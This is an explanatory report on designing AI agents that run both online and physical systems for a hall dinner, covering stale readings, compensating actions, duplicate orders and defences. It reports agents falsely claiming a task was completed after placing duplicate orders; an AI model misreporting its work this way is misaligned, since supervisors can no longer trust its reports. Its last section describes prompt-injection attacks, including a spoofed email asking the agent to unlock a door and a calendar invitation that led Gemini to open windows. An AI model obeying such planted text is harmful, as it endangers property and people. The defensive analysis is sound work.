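The models tended to look things up more often as a conversation got longer, regardless of how much time had passed. This is a poor habit for an agent in a hall. If it checks the cold room at 08:30 and then has nothing to do until 13:50, its reading is more than five hours old, but it may not check again because the conversation has been short.

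### The check-to-use gap

The check-to-use gap is the time between reading a state and acting on it. Computer security specialists call the resulting fault "time-of-check to time-of-use" and have dealt with it for decades, mostly in file systems, where somebody swaps a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this fault in language-model agents. They started with an existing set of 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and kept the 66 that need at least two tool calls and don't involve prompt injection. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. In 56 of the 66, an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed.

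They tried three defences:

- **Rewording the request** so that the agent is less likely to plan a check followed much later by an action. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the calls** and stopping the agent when it is about to make a risky pair. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences, but only 14% in the agent's own.
- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that reading and acting happen together without the model thinking in between. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

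With all three together, the share of executed runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

The 12% looks oddly low, given that 56 of 66 tasks (85%) are open to the fault. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged. If the monitor detects 14% of 55 vulnerable plans, it flags about eight of 66 runs, which is 12%. The drop to 8% would then mean about three fewer flagged runs, and most vulnerable runs would never have been counted. The shorter gap is a more convincing result than this drop.

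*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between checking and acting within a single step. An agent that uses a web browser looks at the page, thinks for several seconds and then clicks, and the page may have changed in the meantime. The paper counts a fault when the state has changed since the check and the same action now applies to a different target or value. In the hall, the agent's records might list a smart plug as controlling the stage lights. If the caretaker then moves the plug to the cold room, "switch off the plug" applies to different equipment, which is a fault. If the caretaker only dusts the plug, the state has changed, but there is no fault because the action still applies to the stage lights.

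Researchers tested ten popular open-source agents on five real websites and nine web pages built to change at set times. Some pages moved their buttons or advertisements. Others updated a value. For example, the price of a ticket rose from $500 to $700 while the agent, which had a limit of $600, was thinking. On others, something expired, such as a one-time password. All ten agents failed every case with updated values or expiring steps, and seven failed all 14 cases. The other three coped with moving buttons because they select a button by its identity on the page instead of its position on the screen.

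The remedy was a small program that records changes to the page while the agent is thinking. Just before the agent acts, the program checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added the program to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced a failure without the program, and none did with it. Telling the agent to watch for page updates made no difference.

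The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of thinking. Its main drawback is needless interruptions, since many websites change constantly for harmless reasons.

Rewording requests, reminding the model about time and warning it about page updates all helped little in these studies. The check worked much better when other software did it. For a hybrid agent, the obvious place for the check is the harness, which can block the agent from unlocking a door unless the latest reading of the relevant fact is recent enough.

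### From a web page to a room

A programmer can often close the gap between a check and an action completely, by locking a file or by combining the two into one step that nothing can interrupt. Nothing in a hall can be locked this way, because the caretaker, the caterers and the guests can open doors, move boxes and pull out plugs at any moment. Locking everyone out of the cold room would also keep out anyone who could rescue the food.

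Some of the remedies still work for physical devices. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds. The cold room's controller can do the same with the command "switch off if the door has stayed shut since 11:00", checking the condition at the moment of switching. The program that records page changes also has a physical counterpart in a door contact, a magnetic switch that registers each opening. If the contact has registered nothing since the last reading, probably nobody has put anything in or taken anything out. The contact would miss a power cut, or somebody turning the thermostat from outside.

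A click takes an instant, but its result can depend on a physical condition that has to last. In such cases, the agent needs repeated readings or an alarm, as well as a check beforehand. If food will stand in a cold room from 14:00 until 18:00, for example, even a perfect reading at 13:55 doesn't show that the room will still be cold at 16:00.

### How quickly a reading goes out of date

Suppose the agent has cooled the room overnight and reads its temperature as 4°C at 08:30. This is a sensible time to check, because cancelling the food is free until 09:00. When the driver arrives at 14:00, how far can the agent trust that reading?

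The answer depends on how often people alter the room, for example by turning the thermostat or leaving the door ajar. If they do so at random, on average once every 11 hours, the chance that nobody alters it within *t* hours is e^(−*t*/11), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one change is 1 − e^(−*t*/11).

| Reading taken at | Hours until 14:00 | Chance of a change by 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
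| 08:30 | 5.5 | 39% |
| 10:55 | 3.08 | 24% |
| 13:55 | 0.083 | 0.8% |

If every change spoiled the €600 of food, the average loss would be €236 when the agent relied on the 08:30 reading and about €5 when it relied on the 13:55 reading. The true losses are lower because many changes are harmless or somebody reverses them, but a second reading costs almost nothing.

However, a reading at 13:55 comes too late to fix much, because restarting the cooling after 11:00 no longer gets a warm room cold in time. The agent should therefore read the temperature shortly before each option expires: at 08:55, while it can still cancel for free; at 10:55, while it can still restart the cooling; and at 13:55, while the driver can still keep the boxes in the van. A 24% risk from 10:55 onward is high, so an alarm that goes off when the temperature starts to rise would be even better.

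The formula can also set an expiry time for each reading. To keep the chance of a change below 5%, the agent can use a reading for −11 × ln(0.95) hours, or about 34 minutes. But air warms slowly. If the thermometer takes 20 minutes to show that somebody has switched the cooling off, a reading is in effect 20 minutes old when it arrives. The chance that the 13:55 reading misleads the agent at 14:00 is then 3.7% instead of 0.8%, and the reading should expire after 14 minutes.

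The weakest part of this calculation is the average of 11 hours between changes. An owner can estimate this figure by logging the cold room for a week, when 15 changes would give an average of about 11 hours. But changes happen mostly when people are in the room. With caterers coming and going on Saturday, the average may be one change an hour, which raises the risk for the 13:55 reading to 8%, even with an instant thermometer, and cuts the expiry time to three minutes. The owner should therefore base the expiry time on the rate of change during the busiest hours.

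### Keeping the record

The first step is to give each fact a source, a time and an expiry. The table shows how part of the record might look on Saturday afternoon.

| Fact | Source | Observed | Expires | Which source wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food due 14:00 to 14:30 | Supplier's page | 13:50 | 14:00 | A driver at the door |
| Cold room at 4°C | Thermometer | 13:55 | 14:09 | The warmer reading |
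| 12 boxes in the cold room | Caretaker's photo | 14:25 | When its door next opens | A photo, over any scan |
| 46 plates in the cupboard | Caretaker's count | Thursday | After the next event | A count, over any order |

The recorded time should be when somebody or something observed the fact, which can be much earlier than when the message arrived. For some facts, it is better to tie the expiry to an event than to a time. The boxes, for example, stay where they are until somebody opens the door. Once a fact expires, the software should show "unknown" instead of the old value. Deciding on expiry times takes the owner an hour or two, and this step adds some lookups later. Signs of failure are facts without a source and plans that rely on expired facts.

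An expiry time alone is not enough. Ren and Zhang compared giving notes a fixed expiry time with checking them before use, in tests where changes came at irregular times. After a change, agents whose notes simply expired succeeded 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 89% for the agent that checked. Expiry also cost 55% to 92% more per success, because the agents threw away many notes that were still true.

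So the second step is to check the facts again just before acting, but only those the action depends on. In Ren and Zhang's tests, checks limited this way raised no false alarms in 3,271 cases where only unrelated records had changed. For example, before unlocking the street door, the agent needs to check that a driver is outside, but not how many plates there are.

Reading a sensor again takes one tool call and perhaps a second. Asking a person or waiting takes longer. In a test that Dai and colleagues ran on health data, a fixed nine-hour observation period raised the cost of observation by 40.6% compared with letting the agent choose, and it did not improve diagnoses. Checking is also pointless when it takes as long as starting again. For example, the caretaker can confirm that there are still 46 plates in the cupboard only by counting them all. If this step fails, the log shows an action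 with no recent reading before it. A sensor whose value never changes is also suspicious, because it may be stuck.

The third step is to confirm deliveries with physical evidence. The agent should not record the food as present, or confirm receipt to the supplier, until somebody in the hall has seen it. The agent should also ask for evidence that only someone who has looked can give. The caretaker can answer "Has the food arrived?" from the car park, but has to go to the cold room to count the boxes and send a photo of them on the shelves, showing the labels.

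A confirmation can become a formality, as it did at the Californian post office. Its inventory listed 137 mailbox keys. The auditors could not find 29 of them, and found four that were not on the list. The station manager had left the inventory and its certification to a supervisor and had not verified either. A hall's owner might have the same problem with an agent's list of keyholders.

Taking a photo takes the caretaker a few minutes, which is reasonable for €600 of food but too much for a packet of napkins. Signs of failure are a missing photo, the wrong number of boxes, or a repeated photo.

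Counting everything would be expensive too, though it can pay off. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (2025), on the same 11 British stores, found that a full stock count raised sales by 11% and that records were more often wrong for perishable goods and frequently restocked products. Cardiff University (2026) describes a model, developed with 1.3 million stock-audit observations, that predicts which records are wrong so that staff can check those first. It flagged more than 80% of "phantom inventory", meaning goods that exist only in the records, before the shops lost significant sales. In the hall, the caretaker's time is better spent counting the chilled food and the glasses than the folding chairs.

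### Deciding which source wins

The fourth step is to decide, before Saturday, which source the agent should rely on when two conflict. Two simple rules for choosing are both unreliable.

When records conflict, an agent can go wrong by believing the newest one. Post office staff scanned the 19 packages as held at the customer's request and then, seconds later, as "Delivered", but the older record was the true one. An agent can also go wrong by believing the majority. The supplier's page, the confirmation email and the tracking app may all show that the food has arrived, but if all three copy the driver's one scan, they count as a single source.

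The agent should usually trust the source closest to what it is checking. It should rely on the supplier's page for what the supplier will charge and when the van is due, and on evidence from the hall for what is in the hall. If the caretaker reports that the boxes are in the cold room, but the cold room's door sensor has registered no opening since 11:00, the boxes are probably in the warm back room and the agent should ask for a photo.

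Sometimes neither source is clearly better. The thermometer by the door shows 4°C, and the caretaker's thermometer shows 9°C on the back shelf. Both may be right. The agent should act on the reading that would be more dangerous to ignore, which here is 9°C. If that reading is wrong, the organiser has made an unnecessary phone call or moved some boxes, whereas ignoring it could make 40 people ill. But before throwing away €600 of food, or doing anything else it can't reverse, the agent should have somebody check again.

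The owner, the organiser and the caretaker need perhaps an hour to agree on these rules, and each disagreement between sources on the day takes a few minutes to resolve. If one source is repeatedly overruled, it is probably broken. If the log contains no disagreements after several months, the software is probably discarding one of the sources before anyone can compare them.

The rules must also cover cases where the better source is missing. Suppose the supplier's page shows "delivered" but no photo has come by 14:45. The agent doesn't know whether there is food in the hall, and no single assumption is safe for everything it might do next. It should treat the boxes as absent when deciding whether to confirm receipt, and as present when deciding whether to keep the cold room running.

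## Ordering the steps and recovering when one fails

When a bank moves €600 between two of its own accounts, its database makes the change all-or-nothing. It locks both accounts, subtracts from one, adds to the other, and only then lets anyone else see the result. If the power fails partway through, the database restores the old balances from its log. Computer scientists call this kind of all-or-nothing change a transaction.

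An agent can't treat a food order and a cold room this way. No single system controls both the supplier's records and the hall's compressor. Nobody can lock the hall for hours while people are working in it, and no log can restore fish that has been warm all afternoon. Separate databases can act together if each first guarantees that it can complete its part and all then do so on a signal. A supplier could perhaps give that guarantee, but a compressor that works when the agent checks it may break ten minutes later.

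Any plan that combines online and physical steps passes through stages where some steps are done and others are not. The agent needs to know what to do if it gets stuck at one of these stages.

### A chain of steps with a way back

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addressed a related problem in databases. Some jobs at banks and insurance companies took hours or days, and locking every record they touched held up everyone else. The paper proposed splitting a long job into a chain of short transactions, called a saga, and giving each transaction a compensating action that could later offset it without erasing it.

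If the steps are *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and the compensating actions are *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ
- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Either every step succeeds, or the system stops partway and runs a compensating action for each completed step, in reverse order. If one step reserved an airline seat, its compensating action subtracts one from the number of reservations. It can't simply restore the earlier number, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled since.

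Suppose the agent has completed three steps for the dinner when the fourth fails at noon on Saturday.

| Step | Compensating action | Cost at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Friday: order the food | Cancel the order | €300 |
| Friday: hire two waiters | Cancel the booking | Whatever their contract says |
| Saturday 05:30: start the cold room | Switch it off | The power used so far |
| Saturday 12:00: start the heating | None, since the boiler did not start | None |

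A saga in its original form would undo the steps in reverse order, switching off the cold room, then cancelling the waiters, then cancelling the food. That is dangerous here because if the supplier replies that the van has already left, €600 of food is on its way to a room that is getting warm. Reverse order usually works in a database because later steps tend to build on earlier ones. In the hall, the food depends on the cold room even though the agent ordered the food first. The agent should cancel the food, wait for the supplier to confirm, and only then switch off the cooling.

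The agent may be able to finish the job instead of undoing it. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system resumes from a saved point and completes the missing steps, by another method if necessary. This is usually better for a dinner, because undoing everything would leave 40 people without a meal. At noon the caretaker still has six hours to borrow electric heaters.

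A compensating action can fail too. "Sagas" proposes, as a practical solution, that a programmer repair it, and notes that the delay does little harm to other users because a waiting saga holds no locks. The same isn't true in a hall, where food keeps getting warmer while somebody works out why the cancellation page returns an error.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also point out that other transactions may have seen a step's result before a saga compensates for it, and that the system doesn't try to notify them. The hall's caretaker, for example, may be driving in to receive a delivery that the agent has just cancelled. So the agent should record who is relying on each step, and contact them if it compensates for that step.

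### What a later step can't undo

Garcia-Molina and Salem say that a transaction that fires a missile may have no compensating action. They suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by asking the bank to stop the payment. Physical steps in a hall vary just as much in how far they can be undone.

| Physical step | What a later action can do | What remains |
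|---|---|---|
| Turn on the heating | Turn it off | Some wasted gas |
| Call in the caretaker | Send the caretaker home | A lost morning, and probably a bill |
| Unlock the street door | Lock it again | Anybody who came in meanwhile |
| Leave the food at 16°C all afternoon | Throw it away | A €600 loss and no dinner |
| Serve that food | Warn the guests and call a doctor | The illness |

A single fault can move down this table as the day goes on. If the agent finds out before 09:00 that the cold room is broken, it can still cancel for free. By 17:00 the food has been thrown away, and by 19:00 no action can adequately compensate. How well an agent recovers therefore depends heavily on how early its plan lets it detect faults.

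### Who chooses the compensating action

Recovery has received less attention than other parts of agent design. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It reports more work on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". But several recent designs adapt the saga to language models, differing in who decides how to undo a step.

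*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system whose plan pairs every operation with a compensating one and records which operations depend on which. One example is a Thanksgiving dinner, where the turkey must be in the oven by 14:00 and somebody must watch the oven. When a step fails, the system follows the recorded dependencies to find what else it has to undo. This would handle the cold room correctly, provided the plan records that the food depends on it.

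*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the compensating actions and the details they need, which the model may make up. The paper's own system logs every tool call. After an error, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If that fails too, it compensates for everything in the log, using the compensating actions specified by the agent's developer. If there are none, it looks for a note from the tool's maker, and it asks a model only as a last resort.

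Perera and colleagues tested this on three tasks with failures the instructions had not mentioned, running each task three times. RAC, their system, succeeded in eight of nine runs. SagaLLM, which they had to repair before it would run, succeeded in four, an ordinary agent with advice on recovering in three, and the same agent without advice in none. In these runs RAC used its last resort, which was to let the model choose the compensating actions. Handwritten compensating actions did equally well on the two tasks where the researchers tried them, so the log may matter more than who writes the pairs.

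In the hardest task, the last of three flight bookings fails and the agent has to cancel the other two. RAC did this in two of three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of three with the more advanced GPT-5.4. The sample is small and the models are older, but these results give an owner no reason to expect that a stronger model will undo completed steps when a later one fails.

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. This is unsafe in a physical place, where RAC would treat unlocking a door for a stranger or serving the starters as harmless because neither can be undone. For physical tools, the owner should treat any action without a known compensating action as irreversible.

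### Holding back what can't be undone

Another approach is to delay irreversible actions until the rest of the plan has succeeded. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent work on a copy of its files and put every outgoing message in an outbox. At the end, the software checks the task as a whole, then either applies the changes to the original files and sends the messages or discards both.

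Cordon's check catches harm from steps that are each safe on their own. In one example, an agent summarises a log that contains a secret key, then posts the summary to a chat channel. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows tested before any harm occurred, while a set of existing defences stopped 14. If a check fails, there is nothing to compensate for because nothing has left the outbox. For messages already sent, all Cordon does is keep the records someone would need to put things right.

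*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether software can undo them and whether it can delay them. The software makes refundable bookings immediately and cancels them if the plan fails. It holds emails, money transfers and physical actions until the plan is complete and all earlier work on the same resources has finished. Whoever connects a tool to the system writes a small adapter that classifies each action and supplies any action needed to undo it.

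In a simulation of a shop's customer service where each call had a 30% chance of failing, Atomix completed 57% of tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. Most alternatives completed 0% to 7%, but restarting from a saved checkpoint reached 53%. With only 30 tasks per method, that is effectively a tie with Atomix. Atomix's advantage was in handling irreversible actions. In a separate test, it held back all 500 emails that should not have been sent and released all 500 that should have been.

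| System | Who chooses the compensating action | What happens to irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | The language model, when it plans | They run when the plan reaches them |
| RAC | The developer, then the tool's maker, then the model | They run at once, and a rollback skips them |
| Cordon | Nobody for local files, which it restores itself | They wait in an outbox for a check of the whole task |
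| Atomix | Whoever writes the tool's adapter | They wait until the plan is complete |

Delaying actions works better for emails than for compressors, and an agent can't test its commands on a spare copy of a cold room. Atomix delays all physical actions by default. That is right for serving food, but if the agent tried to start the cooling, it would only receive a reply that its command was queued, and the room would lose the three hours it needs to cool. The owner should class the cooling as reversible at a small cost, so that it can start early, and keep the delay for steps such as the final payment.

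Even when an agent delays its irreversible actions and releases them together at the end, one can go through and the next can fail permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software above the level of the tools can rule this out. For example, the agent may email 40 guests that the dinner is on and then find that the caterer's payment page rejects the card. It should pay first and email the guests once the caterer has confirmed.

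### Scoring reversibility

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the choice between "reversible" and "irreversible" with a score from 0 to 1. Before an agent makes a change, their software looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. A person has rated the tools beforehand in five tiers:

- An exact inverse exists, which scores *w*, the rater's confidence in the entry.
- An inverse exists while some condition holds, which scores *w* if the condition holds now and 0 if not.
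- A compensating action exists but loses something, which scores *w* × (1 − loss).
- The action uses something up for good, which scores 0.
- The action has an effect outside the system, such as a sent message, which also scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose the rater is certain about the supplier's terms, so *w* = 1, and counts the cancellation fee as a loss of 0.5. An order at 08:50 scores 1 because cancelling is still free. At 09:05 the fee applies, so the same order scores 0.5 and the software blocks it.

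The example also shows a gap in the software's checks. The software scores an order when the agent places it, so the order from 08:50 passes. Ten minutes later the order is half irreversible, although the agent has done nothing. The software can't block this because it checks tool calls, and letting a deadline go by is not a tool call. The agent therefore still has to check the plan before each deadline.

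In customer-service simulations with six models in three settings, the blocking improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations. It helped four weaker models with airline bookings and hurt the stronger ones. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues note that the task score doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented. Many legitimate jobs include an irreversible step, and an agent that may never take one can't finish them. A low score is probably a better reason to put a step last, or to ask for a person's consent, than to forbid it.

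### When "pay" gets no answer

All these methods assume the agent knows which steps have happened. Suppose on Friday afternoon it clicks "pay" for the €600 order and the website times out. The request may never have reached the supplier, it may have gone through with only the confirmation lost, or it may still be on its way. The agent sees the same error message in all three cases, which makes this an ambiguous outcome. If the agent orders again, 80 portions may arrive, and if it doesn't, there may be no food.

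The obvious remedy is to check the supplier's list of orders before trying again, but this can fail if the original order is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs, covering tasks such as charging customers and sending email. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%, because they checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests went through. GPT-6 Astra did best, repeating the action in 25% of these runs.

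Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. A request may have vanished, or it may be due to reach the supplier in an hour. During that hour, everything the agent can look up is the same in both cases. An agent that reorders within ten minutes when the request has vanished will therefore also reorder when it is only late.

Waiting helps only if the supplier guarantees a limit on delays. If it handles or drops every request within Δ minutes, and its order page is at most λ minutes behind, the agent can wait Δ + λ minutes and then take an empty page to mean that the order did not go through. Few suppliers publish such limits. In Li's simulation with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a limit of one hour gave the right result in 84% of runs and took about 50 minutes per task.

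A request identifier, usually called an idempotency key, works better. The agent attaches a unique code to the order, and if the seller receives the same code again, it returns the original order's result instead of creating a second one. In the same simulation, this gave the right result in 92% of runs and took about a minute. Across the faults Li tested, offering identifiers for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

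The remaining duplicates came from careless use of the codes. Agents re-sent a late request with its original code 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. When the original request had no code, 68% of retries produced a duplicate. Twice an agent made up a new code for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both times the action happened twice. The harness should therefore create the code before the first attempt and use the same one for every retry. As *RetryBench* (2026) notes, the receiving system also has to honour the code, which the agent can't arrange by itself.

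In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate order, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a supervisor can't treat that report as evidence that it ordered only once. Agents also made fewer duplicates when they had no web page to check (13%) than when they had one (28% to 31%). Without one, they usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation always knew the truth. A phone call to the supplier may be less reliable than that operator, but it can be better than a web page that is two minutes behind.

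### Choosing what to do next

When an agent can't tell whether an action worked, it can look for more evidence, wait, repeat the request with the same identifier, continue with unrelated steps, offset the action's effects, or hand the problem to a person. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, built software that advises on this choice. It keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far, and blocks any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of them, however unlikely. It recommends the remaining action most likely to complete the task, and declares the task complete only if it is complete in every situation still on the list.

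The researchers ran two small language models through the same 29 simulated cases, once with the software's advice and once with the same evidence but no advice, for 58 pairs of runs. The models safely completed 30 of the 58 runs with advice and nine of the 58 without it. The software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, so the models did worse without advice because they were bad at choosing among the safe actions.

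In a separate comparison without language models, the elaborate planner and a fixed list of rules each completed 28 of 37 cases. This is good news for a hall owner, who can write down rules but probably can't build a planner. But the software had a complete list of the ways each seller's system might behave, which no hall owner has.

For the €600 order, the rules could be:

1. Before paying, create an identifier for this purchase and save it.
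2. After a timeout, record the order as "unknown". Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies this even after a crash. When the software restarts, an action without a confirmed result stays unknown, and the system does not blindly send it again.
3. Look for the order on the supplier's website. If it is there, carry on.
4. If it isn't, and the supplier accepts identifiers, send the order again with the same one.
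5. If the supplier doesn't accept them, wait for as long as it says an order can take, and look again.
6. If it gives no such limit, have the organiser phone and ask the supplier to confirm that only one order will go through.

The agent has time for all of this on Friday afternoon, but not at 08:55 on Saturday. A duplicate order found at 08:58 is free to cancel, but one found at 09:02 costs €300. An agent should therefore place an important order early enough to leave time to sort out a confusing reply.

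Commands to devices can also go unanswered, but the owner can often word them so that repeats are harmless. "Set the cold room to 4°C" has the same effect whether it arrives once or three times, while "lower the temperature by 4°C" makes the room colder each time. "Lock the door" is safe to repeat, but repeating a command that toggles the lock can leave the door unlocked. When the agent sends a request to a person, it can number the job and write "Job 17: if you have already done this, ignore this message". Without the number, a caretaker who receives the request twice may reasonably think there are two deliveries.

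### Testing the cold room while cancelling is free

The agent has to cool the room for three hours to find out whether it reaches 5°C. If the agent starts at 05:30, it knows by 08:30, half an hour before free cancellation ends. If it starts at 10:30, the room is still ready for the earliest delivery, but the agent learns of a fault only at 13:30. Assume the room fails on 5% of such days and the early start costs €4 in extra electricity.

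| Cooling starts | Result known | Cost of cancelling then | Average cancellation cost | Extra power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:30 | 08:30 | €0 | €0 | €4 | €4 |
| 10:30 | 13:30 | €300 | 0.05 × €300 = €15 | €0 | €15 |

The early start saves €11 on average. It is worth its cost whenever the chance of failure per dinner is above 4/300, or about 1.3%.

This assumes that every fault shows up by 08:30, but a compressor can pass the test and break at noon. The early start is still worthwhile if more than 4/15 of faults, or about 27%, show up by 08:30. The later readings and the alarm are needed in either case.

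The agent could also run a shorter test by starting the cooling at 08:00. The temperature should then have dropped by a degree or two by 08:45. That drop would show that the compressor runs, but not that the room will reach 5°C. This test costs about €2 in extra power instead of €4.

The €15 figure leaves out the most serious danger, that somebody serves food that has not been kept cold. It is right only if the agent notices the fault at 13:30 and cancels, the food never comes, and the worst outcome is a cancellation fee. But by then the van may already be on the road, with 40 guests due in four and a half hours and no other dinner, and the organiser may well accept the boxes and hope the food stays safe. With the same news at 08:30, the organiser would have the whole day to find another cold room or change the menu.

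It is better to treat the safe temperature as a fixed limit than to put a price on the risk of spoiled food. The owner first discards any plan that could put warm food on the tables, then compares the costs of the remaining plans. Suppose the owner priced the risk instead, assuming that one in 50 of these faults ended with spoiled fish on the tables and that treatment and claims then came to €20,000. That would add 0.05 × 0.02 × €20,000 = €20 to the cost of the late start, more than everything already in the sum. But the figure of one in 50 is a guess, and the guests have not agreed to risk their health to lower the hall's electricity bill.

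### A rule for the order of steps

The agent should begin with steps that show whether the plan can work and are easy to undo, such as starting the cold room and the heating. Next come steps it can cancel for a known fee, and it should have its test results before that fee rises. It should take irreversible steps last, each only after confirming everything that step depends on. For the dinner, this means testing both the boiler and the cold room before 09:00, since either a hall at 8°C or spoiled fish would ruin the evening.

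The rule has exceptions:

- **Waiting can be irreversible too.** If the only caterer in town has one free slot left, the agent may have to pay a non-refundable deposit before testing anything. Somebody should then compare the deposit with the chance of losing the slot.
- **Emergencies come first.** Nobody should wait for the rest of a plan before calling an ambulance. Keeping doubtful food off the tables can't wait either, although throwing it away can.
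- **Some tests do harm.** Unlocking the street door at 05:30 to see whether the bolt moves leaves the hall open. The agent should run this test when the caretaker is there.
- **Cheap for the agent may not be cheap for others.** An agent can call in the caretaker and cancel again at no cost to itself. After the third wasted trip, the caretaker may stop answering.

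## Limiting what outside messages can set in motion

At 11:15 on Saturday, the hall receives an email in the supplier's name that moves the delivery to 12:15 and includes a request to leave the street door unlocked. A caretaker would probably find that odd and phone the supplier, but an agent might unlock the door without checking. If a burglar wrote the email, this would be a prompt injection, in which an agent treats an outsider's text as an instruction.

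Conventional software keeps instructions and data apart, but a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and has to work out which parts to follow. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and warnings around outside text are useful but do not create a hard boundary. Ideally, a model could use information from such text without letting it change the model's goals or permissions.

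Linking an agent's online and physical systems increases the risk from outside messages, because anyone who can email the agent may be able to get it to unlock a door or use a payment card. A physical message could also trigger an online action. If the agent reads camera images, a printed notice taped to the cold room could lead it to make a payment.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents. The security company Zscaler has found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

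### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

In August 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that such an attack could reach physical devices through a product already on the market. They demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts. In one, a calendar invitation led the assistant to open an apartment's windows. Other attacks made the assistant switch on the boiler, delete calendar events or stream video of the user. The attacker needed to know only the user's email address.

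The researchers rated each threat by its likelihood and by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. They reported that 73% of the threats were high or critical, but their list has 10 of 14, or 71%. They rated opening the windows as critical, mainly because somebody could photograph the occupant, and switching on the boiler as high. These ratings are for a home. A hall's owner would have to redo them, because nobody sleeps in the hall and switching off a full cold room could ruin the dinner.

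The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement that Nassi, Cohen and Yair reproduce on their website, Google says it extended user confirmations to risky operations, including device control, improved its filtering of suspicious links, and added a classifier that looks for malicious instructions. Google says it then reran the original attacks with many variations, and it considers the issues fixed. It calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's live products.

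Nassi and colleagues did not test Google's own fixes, but they estimate that the safeguards they recommend would reduce the risk to medium for the windows and low for the boiler and the lights. The whole reduction comes from making an attack less likely, because they assume that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors and months of preparation. The safeguards would not reduce the harm done by an open window.

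### How well models resist in 2026

Models have become much harder to trick. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* reports that in late 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in July 2026. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

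The safeguards behind these results make an agent safer, but an owner should not rely on them to protect a door. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and an attacker can send the same email to thousands of halls. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat, and a hall's agent gets most of its information through tools and outside content. For some products, little test evidence is available. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, in a comparison from mid-2026, lists no published injection tests from Google for Gemini 3.

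*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 models, also names accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. The email about the door contains such a claim: "The organiser has approved the new time."

Defences that look strong in tests have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, cite earlier work that bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the reported attack success rates for most had been near zero. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a defence inside the model or its instructions cannot control what happens once the model has been fooled. The owner therefore needs limits that still hold when the model obeys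 the attacker.

### Separate credentials for each half

A builder should first divide the passwords and keys among separate components, because later rules are easier to enforce when no single component can do everything. One component reads email and websites but has no access to devices. Another controls the lock, the heating and the cold room but receives no email. The first can pass the second only a few fixed types of data, such as an order number and a time. A third component holds the payment details and accepts purchase requests, but never reveals the card number.

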